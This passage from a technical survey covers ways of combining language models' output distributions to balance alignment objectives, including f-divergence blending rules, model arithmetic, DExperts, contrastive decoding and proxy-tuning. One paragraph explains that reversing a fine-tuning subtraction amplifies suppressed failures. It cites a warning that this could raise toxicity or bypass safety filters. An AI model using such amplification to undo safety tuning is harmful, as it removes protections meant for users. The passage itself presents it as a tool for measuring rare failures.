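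Models can also exchange finished text, which avoids the vocabulary problem. *ThinkFuse* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) monitors how uncertain one reasoning model's predictions are as it writes. When the uncertainty jumps, a second model writes an alternative passage, and the program keeps whichever passage the first model assigns a higher probability. Adding the weaker Ministral-3B to Qwen3-4B raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 53.3% to 73.3%, or six more problems out of 30. An older method that compares passages at every step cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy on another mathematics test from 89.0% to 31.0%. Neither method has objective weights that a user can adjust, so they can replace blending only when the aim is to improve answers rather than to change the balance between objectives.

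## What changes when the penalty is not reverse KL?

Averaging logits suits models trained with a reverse KL penalty, but some developers use other penalties. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) changes the penalty to get more varied responses, because reverse KL tends to concentrate probability on a few. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) changes it to protect more strongly against over-optimisation. Many GRPO models are in effect trained with a forward KL penalty, whether or not their developers intended it. Each penalty has its own rule for combining models, and the normalising constant is usually harder to remove than with reverse KL.

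### A family of penalties

An f-divergence compares two distributions by applying a convex function f to the ratio of their probabilities:

D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y) · f(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

The function must satisfy f(1) = 0, so that a policy identical to the reference pays nothing, and must be strictly convex around 1, so that any other policy pays something. With u standing for the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), the common choices are:

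| Penalty | f(u) | f′(u) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | log u + 1 |
| Forward KL | −log u | −1/u |
| Jensen–Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | log(2u/(1 + u)) |
| α-divergence, 0 < α < 1 | (u^(1−α) − (1 − α)u − α) / (α(α − 1)) | (1 − u^(−α))/α |

The α-divergence approaches reverse KL as α approaches 0 and forward KL as α approaches 1. Jensen–Shannon treats the two distributions symmetrically.

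Published tables sometimes give different derivatives for the same divergence. *Empirical Risk Minimization with f-Divergence Regularization* (2026) proves that adding a multiple of (u − 1) to f shifts f′ by a constant but leaves the divergence unchanged. The constant also cancels when models are combined with weights that sum to one. However, the table that Shi and colleagues print has a real error in its entry for the α-divergence, where f has the wrong sign although f′ is right. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) repeats the error.

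### The general rule

The derivation follows the same path as for reverse KL. To maximise the average of R_i minus β · D_f(π ‖ π_ref), set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier λ_i to make the probabilities sum to one. The result is

R_i(y) = β · f′(π_i(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ_i.

So f′ does the work that the logarithm did before: it turns a model's probabilities back into its reward, up to a constant. Taking the weighted sum of the rewards and solving for the policy gives

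π_w(y) = π_ref(y) · (f′)⁻¹( Σ_i w_i f′(π_i(y)/π_ref(y)) − c ),

where (f′)⁻¹ is the inverse function of f′ and c is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. In words, a program divides each model's probability by the reference's, applies f′, averages the results, subtracts c, undoes f′, and multiplies by the reference probability.

For reverse KL, the inverse of f′ is an exponential. Subtracting c inside an exponential is the same as dividing by exp(c) outside it, so c is log Z and the rule becomes the geometric mixture. Reverse KL is the only penalty that lets c be factored out this way. If subtracting c always multiplied the result by some factor k(c), the inverse g of f′ would satisfy g(t − c) = k(c) · g(t) for all t and c. The only increasing functions that satisfy this are exponentials, so f′ would have to be a logarithm.

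The normalizing constant is easy to misplace. Wang and colleagues first write the optimal policy with a factor of 1/Z in front, which is correct only for reverse KL, and then derive the general form with the constant inside. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also puts it inside.

### Forward KL, worked through

For forward KL, f′(u) is −1/u, and the rule becomes

π_w(y) = π_ref(y) / (c + Σ_i w_i π_ref(y)/π_i(y)).

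Without c, the formula would give the weighted harmonic mean of the models' probabilities. Summed over all responses, these means come to less than one unless the models agree, so c has to be negative. A negative c reduces every denominator by the same amount, which raises the probability by the largest factor for responses whose denominators are already small. These are the responses that the models together favour most strongly over the reference.

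The earlier example about inflation shows the size of the effect when both specialists are trained with forward KL instead. The rewards, uniform reference, β = 1 and equal weights stay the same.

| | Textbook | Cartoon | Plain | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_1 (accuracy) | 0.538 | 0.101 | 0.259 | 0.101 |
| π_2 (simplicity) | 0.101 | 0.538 | 0.259 | 0.101 |
| Average of π_ref/π_i | 1.465 | 1.465 | 0.965 | 2.465 |
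| The same plus c = −0.373 | 1.092 | 1.092 | 0.592 | 2.092 |
| Optimal blend | 0.229 | 0.229 | 0.422 | 0.120 |
| Harmonic mean, rescaled | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.369 | 0.145 |
| Geometric mixture | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.313 | 0.123 |

Dividing 0.25 by each entry in the fourth row gives the fifth row. Rescaling the harmonic mean instead of using c lowers the probability of the plain explanation by about five percentage points. Averaging the models' logits, as one would for reverse KL, gives the geometric mixture and lowers that probability by eleven points. The penalised scores are 0.995 for the optimal blend, 0.987 for the rescaled harmonic mean and 0.973 for the geometric mixture, so using the wrong rule lowers the score only slightly in this small case.

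Finding c is simple when the possible responses can be listed. The sum of their probabilities falls steadily as c rises, so a program can start from the lower and upper bounds given by Shi and colleagues and keep halving the interval. This is impractical for complete texts because there are far too many to list.

A program could run the same search over the vocabulary at every step. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2026) does this in reinforcement learning, but it penalises the divergence at each step of the policy's own path. Those penalties add up to the penalty on the complete response for reverse KL, but generally not for the other divergences in the table. For those divergences, even a perfect solution to the step-by-step problem would generally optimise a different objective.

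### Leaving the constant out

MOD drops c and searches for the response with the highest value of

π_ref(y) · (f′)⁻¹( Σ_i w_i f′(π_i(y)/π_ref(y)) ).

Shi and colleagues justify this by changing the problem as they did for reverse KL. They look for the response that is most probable under the reference model among those whose weighted reward reaches some threshold. Their Theorem 1, motivated by the Legendre transform from convex optimisation, also covers other penalties because its proof needs only a second factor that increases with the weighted reward.

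That argument would work for any increasing function of the reward and any value of c. It guarantees only that no response has a higher reference probability than the winner without having a lower reward. Many responses can meet this condition, and the theorem does not identify which of them has the right balance of reward and reference probability for the chosen β. Under reverse KL, the winner is also the optimal policy's most probable response because the constant multiplies every response equally, but this may not be true under other penalties.

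Suppose the reference in the inflation example gives the textbook definition a probability of 0.35, the cartoon 0.25, and the other two answers 0.2 each. After forward-KL training, the optimal blend gives the plain explanation most often, with probability 0.347, compared with 0.325 for the textbook definition. The search without c returns the textbook definition, which has a value of 0.234, compared with 0.200 for the plain explanation. Both answers satisfy the theorem, the plain explanation with a threshold of 1.5 and the textbook definition with a threshold of 1.

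There is a second complication, which is that the token-by-token rule uses the probability of the whole text so far, including the candidate token. For reverse KL this makes no difference to a greedy search. The earlier text contributes the same factor to every candidate, so the program can look at next-token probabilities alone. For forward KL, the quantity to minimise is

Σ_i [w_i / π_i(text so far)] · [1 / π_i(next token)],

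which means that the models' effective weights depend on what has already been written. The model that found the text less likely gains influence. Suppose the first model considers the text so far 100 times as probable as the second does. With equal nominal weights, the second model now has 99% of the say.

This can change the next word. Suppose the first model gives "Yes" and "Ask" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.3. If the weights are reset to equal at this token, the harmonic mean is slightly higher for "Yes", at 0.17 against 0.15. With the correct weights, which here favor the second model by a factor of 100, it is higher for "Ask", at 0.29 against 0.10. A factor of 100 is not unusual after a few sentences, so over a long response each token comes to depend almost entirely on the model that gave the preceding text the lowest probability. A program that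 applies the harmonic mean to next-token probabilities alone follows a different rule.

### The same divergence, used for pooling

For the α-divergence, the reference cancels once c is gone, and what remains is proportional to

[Σ_i w_i π_i(y)^(−α)]^(−1/α).

This is one of the generalised means that Chan and colleagues derive by minimising the average α-divergence between a blend and the models in it. Their problem is easy to confuse with this one, but it has no reward, reference model or β, and its normalising constant always sits outside the formula. Here, the divergence measures how far each model moved from the reference during training.

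An α-divergence gives an exponent of α when it is used for pooling and −α when it is the training penalty. For example, the blend that minimises the average forward KL divergence to the models is the arithmetic mixture, with an exponent of 1. For models trained with a forward KL penalty, the rule without c is the harmonic mean, with an exponent of −1. At α = 0, which is reverse KL, both are the geometric mixture.

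The penalised objective can still be written as a constant minus β times an average distance to the models, but for most penalties that distance involves the reference too. For forward KL it is

Σ_y π_ref(y) · [π(y)/π_i(y) − 1 − log(π(y)/π_i(y))].

A training method can use an f-divergence and still need no new rule. *f-PO* (2024) uses one to pull the model towards the policy that is optimal under the usual reverse KL penalty. The choice of divergence affects how training approaches that policy but not the policy itself, so averaging logits remains the appropriate rule for models that get close to it.

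### Penalties that erase information

For all four penalties in the table, f is a barrier function, meaning that its derivative falls without limit as u approaches zero. As a response's probability nears zero, lowering it further therefore raises the penalty faster than any finite reward can offset, so every response that is possible under the reference stays possible. For their main results, Shi and colleagues also require f to be smooth and strongly convex.

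The chi-squared divergence, with f(u) = (u − 1)², has no such barrier. Its derivative at zero is −2, so a response with a low enough reward gets zero probability. In the inflation example, with a uniform reference and β = 0.25, the accuracy specialist gives the textbook definition a probability of 0.625, the plain explanation 0.375, and the other two answers zero. This model would be the same if the cartoon's accuracy reward were −10 instead of 0. But the best policy for the equally weighted reward would change. It gives the cartoon a probability of 0.25 when that accuracy reward is 0, and zero when it is −10. Because the specialists are the same in both cases, nobody can tell from them which policy is best.

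Total variation, with f(u) = |u − 1|/2, erases even more information about the reward. Moving probability between any two responses adds β per unit to the penalty. If a single response is best, the optimal policy takes all the probability from responses whose reward is more than β lower, gives it to the best response, and leaves the rest as they were in the reference. We can then tell from the model which responses were more than β below the best, but almost nothing else about how good they are.

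Shi and colleagues' Theorem 3 generalizes this to an impossibility result. It covers any penalty without a barrier and any method that uses only the reference policy, the single-objective policies and the weights. For any number C, there are rewards for which the method's policy scores at least C below some other policy, both in weighted reward and in weighted reward minus the penalty.

The proof chooses rewards based on the method's output. Each of two specialists always gives the response that scores highest on its own objective, and that response scores very badly on the other objective. Of the remaining responses, the proof makes the one with the least probability under the method a good compromise and makes the others poor. This does not change the specialists, because each one's top response still scores far higher on its own objective. With four responses, the method gives the good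 compromise at most half the time. The simplest case is f = 0 (no penalty), which is the earlier example where two responses could swap rewards without affecting either specialist.

This worst case requires rewards that grow with C. If the penalty is strong enough that no response's reward is more than 2β below the reference's average, no response loses all its probability under chi-squared. Because f′ is a straight line, averaging and undoing it then gives the plain average of the models' probabilities, which already sums to one. The arithmetic mixture is therefore the exact optimum, c is zero, and sampling from the mixture only requires picking a model at random. In the inflation example, the condition holds at β = 0.5. At a typical β of 0.1, it fails for almost any prompt, because some possible responses will be more than 0.2 points worse than average.

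Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by adding the two penalties, with f(u) = ½(u − 1)² + u log u. The KL part supplies the barrier, and the chi-squared part limits how much training can raise the probability of any response. With rewards between 0 and R_max, that probability can grow by a factor of at most roughly 1 + R_max/β, compared with exp(R_max/β) for KL alone. The derivative of f is u + log u, so combining models trained with this penalty resembles a geometric mixture for responses they make much less likely than the reference does, and an arithmetic mixture for responses they make much more likely.

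### Tests with other penalties

Wang and colleagues extended DPO to other penalties by replacing the logarithm in its training loss with f′. They call the result f-DPO. They trained Pythia 2.8B on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue and measured both its accuracy on human preferences and the variety of its responses:

| Penalty | Accuracy (%) | Entropy (higher is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
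| Reverse KL | 67.2 | 12.25 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8 | 12.31 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.8 | 12.85 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7 | 12.90 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.4 | 12.98 |
| Forward KL | 54.3 | 13.01 |

Forward KL gave the most variety, but its accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two responses. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) also describes forward-KL DPO as known to underperform standard DPO. PPO became unstable when Wang and colleagues put a forward KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty into the reward. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) still uses these penalties to counter the loss of variety in models trained on problems with checkable answers.

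Shi and colleagues repeated both of their DPO experiments with f-DPO models, using Jensen–Shannon divergence and α-divergences with α = 0.3 and 0.5, but not forward KL. With the Alpaca-7B models, tuned on comparisons from the BeaverTails safety dataset, MOD generally achieved better trade-offs than parameter averaging under every penalty. They published these results only as plots.

For the three Mistral-7B models they give numbers, which are again averages over five quality ratings with equal weights:

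| Penalty | MOD | Parameter averaging | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 59.5 | 57.8 | 59.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 59.4 | 57.6 | 58.5 |
| α = 0.3 | 56.0 | 54.4 | 57.2 |
| α = 0.5 | 56.4 | 51.7 | 56.9 |

MOD beats parameter averaging in every row, but with the α-divergences it no longer beats the best single model. The single models are also weaker with these divergences, which fits what Wang and colleagues found.

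For the Jensen–Shannon row, Shi and colleagues' code decodes the models by averaging log-probabilities, as for reverse KL, so the row does not test the Jensen–Shannon rule. Shi and colleagues did this to avoid numerical problems and because they consider the two penalties "inherently similar". The penalties are similar for responses a model has made much less likely, where both derivatives behave like log u. For responses it has made more likely, which a search tends to find, the Jensen–Shannon derivative levels off at log 2 while the reverse-KL derivative keeps growing.

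Only the two α-divergence rows therefore use a rule other than the geometric mixture. Blending still worked reasonably well under these penalties, but Shi and colleagues do not report decoding the same models by averaging logits, so the results do not show whether matching the rule to the penalty makes any difference.

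## What else can formulas over output distributions express?

Averaging logits is only one way to combine the outputs of several models. *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) describes model arithmetic, in which a developer adds, subtracts and otherwise combines output distributions. In the paper's notation, a model's name stands for its log-probabilities. If M is a chat model and M_formal is the same model with an instruction to be formal, the formula 2M_formal − M pushes the output further from M than the instruction alone does. This requires no training, because the "models" can be one network with different prompts.

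### Weights that depend on the token

Suppose Q_1, …, Q_n are next-token distributions, and f_i(v) is the weight of Q_i for the token v. The weights can be negative and can also depend on the text so far. Dekoninck and colleagues look for the distribution P that minimises

Σ_i Σ_v P(v) · f_i(v) · log [P(v) / Q_i(v)].

If the weights are the same for every token, this is the average KL divergence that the geometric mixture minimises. The general solution is

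P(v) ∝ exp[(1/F) · Σ_i f_i(v) log Q_i(v)], where F = Σ_i f_i(v).

The proof, in an appendix, requires F to be positive and the same for every token, and every Q_i to give every token some probability. The quantity to minimise is then F times the KL divergence from P to the solution, plus a constant. A negative F would turn the minimum into a maximum. If F varied between tokens, the normalising constant would remain inside the formula, as it does for penalties other than reverse KL. A developer can avoid this by adjusting one model's weight until the total is the same for every token.

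The solution divides by F, so its exponents always sum to one, and a formula can be much stronger than it looks. In M − 0.6 M_toxic, F is 0.4, so the exponents are 2.5 and −1.5.

### Classifiers and unions

A classifier C estimates the probability that a text has some attribute, such as being formal. The term λC adds λ to the weight of a distribution proportional to C and subtracts λ from the weight of a uniform distribution, so F does not change. The formula M + λC gives each token v a probability proportional to M(v) · C^λ, where C scores the text with v added. Scoring the whole vocabulary would take too long, so the program runs the classifier only on the most likely tokens and uses the score of the text so far for the rest.

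For each token, the union of Q_1 and Q_2 gives all the weight to the distribution that assigns it the higher probability, so the result is proportional to max(Q_1, Q_2). Giving all the weight to the distribution with the lower probability instead produces an intersection, proportional to min(Q_1, Q_2). When applied to next-token probabilities, these two operations are the extremes of the family of generalised means.

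The union is most useful in a subtraction. Let M_toxic be the model M with an extra opening sentence that announces a threatening and profane conversation. In M − 0.96 union(M_toxic, M), F is 0.04, and dividing by it gives

P(v) ∝ M(v)^25 / max(M_toxic(v), M(v))^24.

If a token is at least as likely under M as under M_toxic, the right-hand side is M(v), so these tokens keep their odds relative to one another. Otherwise it is M(v) · [M(v)/M_toxic(v)]^24. For a token with a probability of 0.02 under M and 0.03 under M_toxic, this multiplies the probability under M by (2/3)^24, or about 0.00006. The plain subtraction M − 0.6 M_toxic suppresses the token much less, multiplying its probability by (2/3)^1.5, or about 0.54, and it also changes the relative odds of tokens unrelated to toxicity. The table shows these factors before rescaling.

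| M_toxic(v) / M(v) | M − 0.6 M_toxic | M − 0.96 union(M_toxic, M) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.83 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.54 | 0.00006 |

The third row shows a weakness of the union formula. A harmless word that is 10% more likely after the toxic opening loses 90% of its probability.

### Toxicity and finer control

Dekoninck and colleagues tested these formulas on 2,000 toxic messages from 4chan's "politically incorrect" forum. Three models wrote short replies, and an automatic classifier, the Perspective API, scored the replies for toxicity. The numbers in brackets are perplexities, which are lower when the unmodified model M assigns the replies higher probability. Lower values are better for both toxicity and perplexity.

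| Formula | Llama-2-13b | Pythia-12b | MPT-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.288 (13.5) | 0.264 (22.9) | 0.269 (19.8) |
| M + C | 0.234 (14.7) | 0.212 (24.4) | 0.241 (20.6) |
| M − 0.6 M_toxic | 0.208 (12.7) | 0.183 (32.4) | 0.190 (23.1) |
| M − 0.96 union(M_toxic, M) | 0.201 (11.1) | 0.170 (22.9) | 0.193 (19.7) |
| The same + 0.04 C | 0.172 (11.4) | 0.148 (23.9) | 0.174 (20.3) |

The second and third formulas are the earlier methods FUDGE and PREADD. The union's advantage over PREADD is mostly in perplexity. The union reduces toxicity slightly more than PREADD with two models and slightly less with the third. GPT-4 preferred the union's replies to PREADD's by 40% to 38% with Llama, and by eight or nine points with the other two models. Adding a classifier makes a clearer difference. The classifier's weight is only 0.04, but F is also 0.04, so its exponent is 1, as in M + C.

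A second test measured how precisely the weights control an attribute. The researchers built two formulas from prompted versions of a Llama-2 chat model, varied one weight at a time, and scored the responses to 1,000 tasks with automatic measures of properties such as formality and cheerfulness. Each attribute increased smoothly with its weight, in most cases roughly linearly. The formulas' highest perplexity was 6.2, compared with 4.8 for the worst prompted model alone.

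The exception was sport, which Dekoninck and colleagues controlled with λ union(M_helpful, M_sports) + (1 − λ) M_helpful. This formula raises the probability of only those tokens that the sports prompt makes more likely. At λ = 1, it raises each one by a factor of M_sports/M_helpful, just as switching from the helpful prompt to the sports prompt would. When λ exceeded 1, the responses contained more about sport than prompting alone could produce.

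### Faster sampling from a formula

A formula with four models normally needs four model calls per token. Speculative sampling, a technique for speeding up a single large model, can reduce this number. A faster model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes less time than generating them one by one. If the proposal distribution is P_1 and the intended one is P_2, the program makes the output follow P_2 exactly by keeping a proposed token v with probability min(1, P_2(v)/P_1(v)). When it rejects a token, it discards everything after it and draws a replacement from the positive part of P_2 − P_1, rescaled to sum to 1.

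Dekoninck and colleagues use part of a formula to propose tokens and the rest to check them. In the earlier question about combining two medicines, the helpful model could propose the first word on its own. With equal weights, the program would keep the proposed word nearly 60% of the time, because the helpful model's probabilities overlap with the blend's by that much. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, it would keep the word 83% of the time. In longer formulas, the program uses each term to check the tokens that passed the previous checks, and it can wait for a different number of tokens before each term's check.

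In tests with Llama-2-13b-Chat, a simple table of likely next words made the first guesses. Formulas that combined two versions of the model then needed 1.03 to 1.12 model calls per token instead of 2. Two formulas that combined four versions needed 1.32 and 1.44 calls instead of 4. The one needing 1.32 calls ran 2.24 times as fast, with time per token falling from 97.0 to 43.3 milliseconds.

The method cannot delay evaluating classifier terms in this way, and it needs more calls as the added terms get stronger. The tests also used one network with different prompts. The output distributions of models tuned for conflicting objectives probably overlap less, so the method would save fewer calls with them. It also doesn't reduce the error from combining models token by token, because it reproduces the token-level distribution exactly.

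### What does each subtraction remove?

Several earlier methods are also formulas of this kind, and they differ mainly in which model they subtract. DExperts, which Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, developed to make GPT-2 less toxic, adds the difference between two fine-tuned models to the base model's logits h:

h + α(h⁺ − h⁻).

The "expert" h⁺ comes from a model fine-tuned on non-toxic online comments, and the "anti-expert" h⁻ from one fine-tuned on toxic comments. Whatever the two have in common, such as the style of online comments, cancels. Across 10,000 harmless prompts, the probability that at least one of 25 short continuations was toxic fell from 0.52 for GPT-2 to 0.13 with α = 2. Generating from the non-toxic expert alone gave 0.46, so most of the benefit came from the contrast with the anti-expert. Reusing the base model as the expert gave 0.19 but made the text less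 fluent. In that version, the difference between the models reflects the style of online comments as well as toxicity. Training the anti-expert on about 650 toxic comments was enough for a substantial improvement.

Contrastive decoding subtracts a much smaller general model. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, start from the observation that small models are even more prone to repetition and incoherence than large ones. They search for text that maximises

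log π_large − log π_small.

Without a further rule, this formula can reward nonsense and penalise obvious continuations. In one example, the large model gave the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion, but the small model gave it far less, so "NetMessage" scored highest. Meanwhile, both models gave about 99% probability to completing "unic" as "unicorn", so the correct ending scored almost nothing. Li and colleagues therefore consider only tokens to which the large model gives at least a tenth of the probability of its most likely token. On average, human judges preferred the results for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that samples from the most likely tokens.

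In classifier-free guidance, which Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted from image generation, the program subtracts the same model without its prompt:

h_bare + γ(h_prompt − h_bare).

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary prompting, and larger values exaggerate the effect of the prompt. A developer can also replace the empty prompt with a negative prompt, which describes what the text should move away from. With γ = 1.5, LLaMA-7B's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 73.6% to 81.3%. But all four LLaMA models did worse on TriviaQA and BoolQ, two question-answering tests. On mathematics problems, a little guidance improved accuracy but a lot reduced it, even though the answers still had the right format.

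Reversing a subtraction can also make rare failures frequent enough to study. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) starts with a model M and a version N fine-tuned to suppress some failure, then uses the formula h_M + α(h_M − h_N) to make that failure more common. If fine-tuning reduced a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.0001, setting α = 1 raises it to about 0.01. Because each sample's probability is known both with and without amplification, researchers can use importance weights to estimate how often the failure occurs without amplification. Anyone can also use this method to cause harm, and Dekoninck and colleagues warn that model arithmetic could increase toxicity and perhaps bypass built-in safety filters.

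### A small model's tuning as a reward for a large one

Mitchell and colleagues realised that a small model's implicit reward could guide a large one. Their method, emulated fine-tuning, combines a large untuned model with a small model before and after tuning:

π(y) ∝ π_large(y) · π_tuned(y) / π_small(y).

For complete responses, this is exactly the policy that tuning the large model on the small pair's implicit reward would produce, with the same β. The program applies it token by token, which Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge is an approximation. They found that a larger base model mainly made responses more factual, while larger models for the tuning ratio mainly made them more helpful. Replacing the small tuned model with the large one improved factuality, and combining a large base with small-scale tuning achieved nearly 70% of that improvement.

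For the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness rewards described earlier, the formula becomes

π(y) ∝ π_large(y) · [π_help(y)/π_small(y)]^λ · [π_safe(y)/π_small(y)]^(1−λ).

If the large and small models are the same, this formula gives the geometric mixture of the two specialists. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter base with a 70-billion-parameter one gave better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness, without tuning the large model. A developer can therefore train small specialists and still benefit from a much larger model's knowledge.

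Emulated fine-tuning also suits speculative sampling, because the small tuned model predicts most tokens well. When the small model proposed eight tokens at a time, the speed on one set of questions rose from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second, compared with 9.3 for the tuned 70-billion-parameter model on its own.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, use the same formula under the name proxy-tuning. Across five measures of knowledge, reasoning and safety, it closed 91% of the gap between the untuned and tuned versions of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and 88% for the 70-billion version. These averages hide large differences between tasks:

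| | Untuned 70B | Tuned 7B | Proxy-tuned 70B | Tuned 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (AlpacaFarm) | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Truthful and informative (TruthfulQA) | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
| Mathematics (GSM) | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Coding (CodexEval) | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 |

The coding row uses a different small model, trained on code, and is not included in the average. Proxy-tuning beats direct tuning on truthfulness but closes only about half the gap in mathematics and a third in coding. With the 13-billion-parameter base, the coding score was 65.7, lower than the small code model scored alone. Proxy-tuning seems to transfer style and format better than skill.

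Later work relaxes some of the requirements. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) converts predictions to bytes so that the models can have different vocabularies. This let a pair of one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models steer Llama-3.1-8B to better results than either the Llama model or the small tuned model alone. Merchant and Levy, who use a small pair to suppress knowledge in a large model, found that the pair can consist of trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two and need almost no compute.

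They also describe how the method can fail when the models predict different formats. Suppose the large model begins a list of recommendations with "1." and is about to name a company, while the small models predict a stock-market symbol or a bullet point. The difference between the small models at that step is then mostly noise. If only one of them predicts the large model's format, the differences in format no longer cancel and can distort the answer.

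### Which formulas are optimal?

Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so optimality alone is not a reason to use one. It is more informative to ask whether a developer would recognise and want that reward. The table writes each formula as a reference distribution multiplied by an exponential of some reward.

| Method | Formula | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | π_bare · (π_prompt / π_bare)^γ | How strongly the text suggests the prompt |
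| DExperts | π · (π⁺ / π⁻)^α | How much more typical the text is of non-toxic comments than of toxic ones |
| Emulated fine-tuning, proxy-tuning | π_large · π_tuned / π_small | What tuning taught the small model to prefer |
| Subtracting a union | M · min(1, M / M_toxic)^24 | A penalty for each token that M_toxic prefers |
| Contrastive decoding | π_large / π_small | No reference to combine a reward with |

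For the first three methods, the formula is exactly optimal if applied to complete responses. Classifier-free guidance, for instance, is DeRa with a prompt in place of tuning. Bayes' rule makes π_prompt/π_bare proportional to the probability of the prompt given the text, so the formula is optimal when the reward is the logarithm of that probability and β = 1/γ.

The union's reward is stranger, because it is a sum over tokens and good tokens add nothing to it. Plain subtraction lets a response offset a toxic word with many words to which the toxic model assigns low probability. The union formula prevents this, which may be what a developer wants from a safety filter. But the reward depends on how the tokenizer splits the text, so it is better to treat the formula as a useful heuristic.

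Contrastive decoding is also a heuristic. Its exponents sum to zero, which violates the condition that F must be positive. The resulting formula contains no copy of the reference model, so the method relies on the rule about plausible tokens to keep improbable text improbable.

Even the formulas with sensible rewards are only approximately optimal in practice, because programs apply them one token at a time. Sanchez and colleagues write the token-level and whole-text versions of guidance as if they were proportional, which leaves out the normalising factor at each step. Similarly, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) prove in *What does guidance do?* that guided diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, do not sample from the distribution that originally motivated guidance.

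In *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026) identify a case where the token-level formula is exact. They multiply a base model by the ratio π_i/π_base for every specialist, and assume that at most one specialist differs from the base at any step. All the other ratios are then 1, so the product is the active specialist's distribution, which already sums to one. For example, one specialist might change every A in a text to B, and another every C to D. A mathematical proof that needs different techniques at different steps could also fit this pattern. Helpfulness and harmlessness usually do not, since both can affect the same word.

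These formulas have also been used to predict the result of training. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) uses models already tuned on some rewards to predict the policy that reinforcement learning would produce for a new one. If the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones, the general formula derived earlier gives this policy. In experiments mostly with the small model Qwen3-0.6B, the formula recovered most of the reward gained by actual training, often with errors no larger than the difference between two training runs.

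The formula can also work for rewards that are not weighted sums of the existing ones. Hamidieh and colleagues tuned 20 models on different rewards, such as readability and variety of vocabulary, and found that the models' log-ratios varied in only about half as many independent ways as the rewards did. A policy for a new reward may therefore be close to some combination of existing policies even if the reward is not close to a combination of existing rewards. They check this before generating anything by measuring how well the existing log-ratios predict the new reward on a sample of responses, and recommend training a new model when the prediction is poor.

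## How do per-objective reward and value models steer a frozen model?

Combining full policies means running a complete tuned model for every objective. A cheaper design keeps one model frozen and trains a small guide for each objective, which is a network that scores possible next tokens. At each step the program adds the weighted scores to the frozen model's logits, so the probability of token v after the text s is proportional to

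π_ref(v | s) · exp(Σ_i w_i g_i(s, v) / β),

where π_ref is the frozen model and g_i(s, v) is the score from guide i. A new objective needs only one more small guide, and a guide can steer a model too large for the developer to tune. The formula gives the optimal policy exactly if the weighted scores add up to the soft value of the weighted reward. How close real guides come depends on what their scores estimate.

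### Why not use the reward model itself?

A reward model learns from finished responses, but guiding a frozen model requires scoring unfinished ones. For example, an answer about combining two medicines might begin "You can take both" and continue with either "as often as you like" or "only if your pharmacist agrees". The value of the opening depends on which continuation follows, but the reward model scores it as if it were the whole answer, which would be reckless advice.

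Some methods use the reward model anyway. ARGS applies it to the unfinished text. Transfer-Q completes the response for each candidate token and scores the result, which avoids the mismatch but is slow. With ten candidates at every step, a 200-token answer requires about 200,000 generated tokens. *LLMdoctor* compares ARGS, Transfer-Q and GenARM, whose guide is trained to score tokens directly, with a model tuned by DPO, using 300 dialogue prompts and GPT-4o as the judge. With ties counted as half a win, ARGS won 26% of its comparisons with the DPO model, Transfer-Q won 33% and GenARM won 52%.

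The mismatch matters less at natural breaks in the text. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B to generate several versions of the next sentence or paragraph, and kept the one that a reward model for complete responses scored highest. Guiding the model towards helpfulness raised the average helpfulness score from 0.575 to 0.671, although both the guidance and the scores came from trained reward models.

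### Predicting the outcome from a prefix

One remedy is a value model, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished response. Mudgal and colleagues used such a network, which they call a prefix scorer, in their 2023 method Controlled Decoding. In the recipe known as CD-FUDGE, the frozen model writes many responses, the reward model scores each finished one, and the value model U learns to predict that score from every prefix. Its loss for one response is

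Σ_t [U(x, y_1 … y_t) − R(x, y)]².

Squared error is lowest when the prediction is the average, so U converges to the expected reward when the frozen model completes the response. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) trains one value function per objective this way. The program then samples several continuations from the frozen model and selects one by its weighted value, using weights that prioritize the worst-performing objective.

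PPO also trains a value model, which predicts the reward a partial text will receive if the tuned policy, rather than the original one, finishes it. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) points out that developers usually discard this model when they release the tuned policy.

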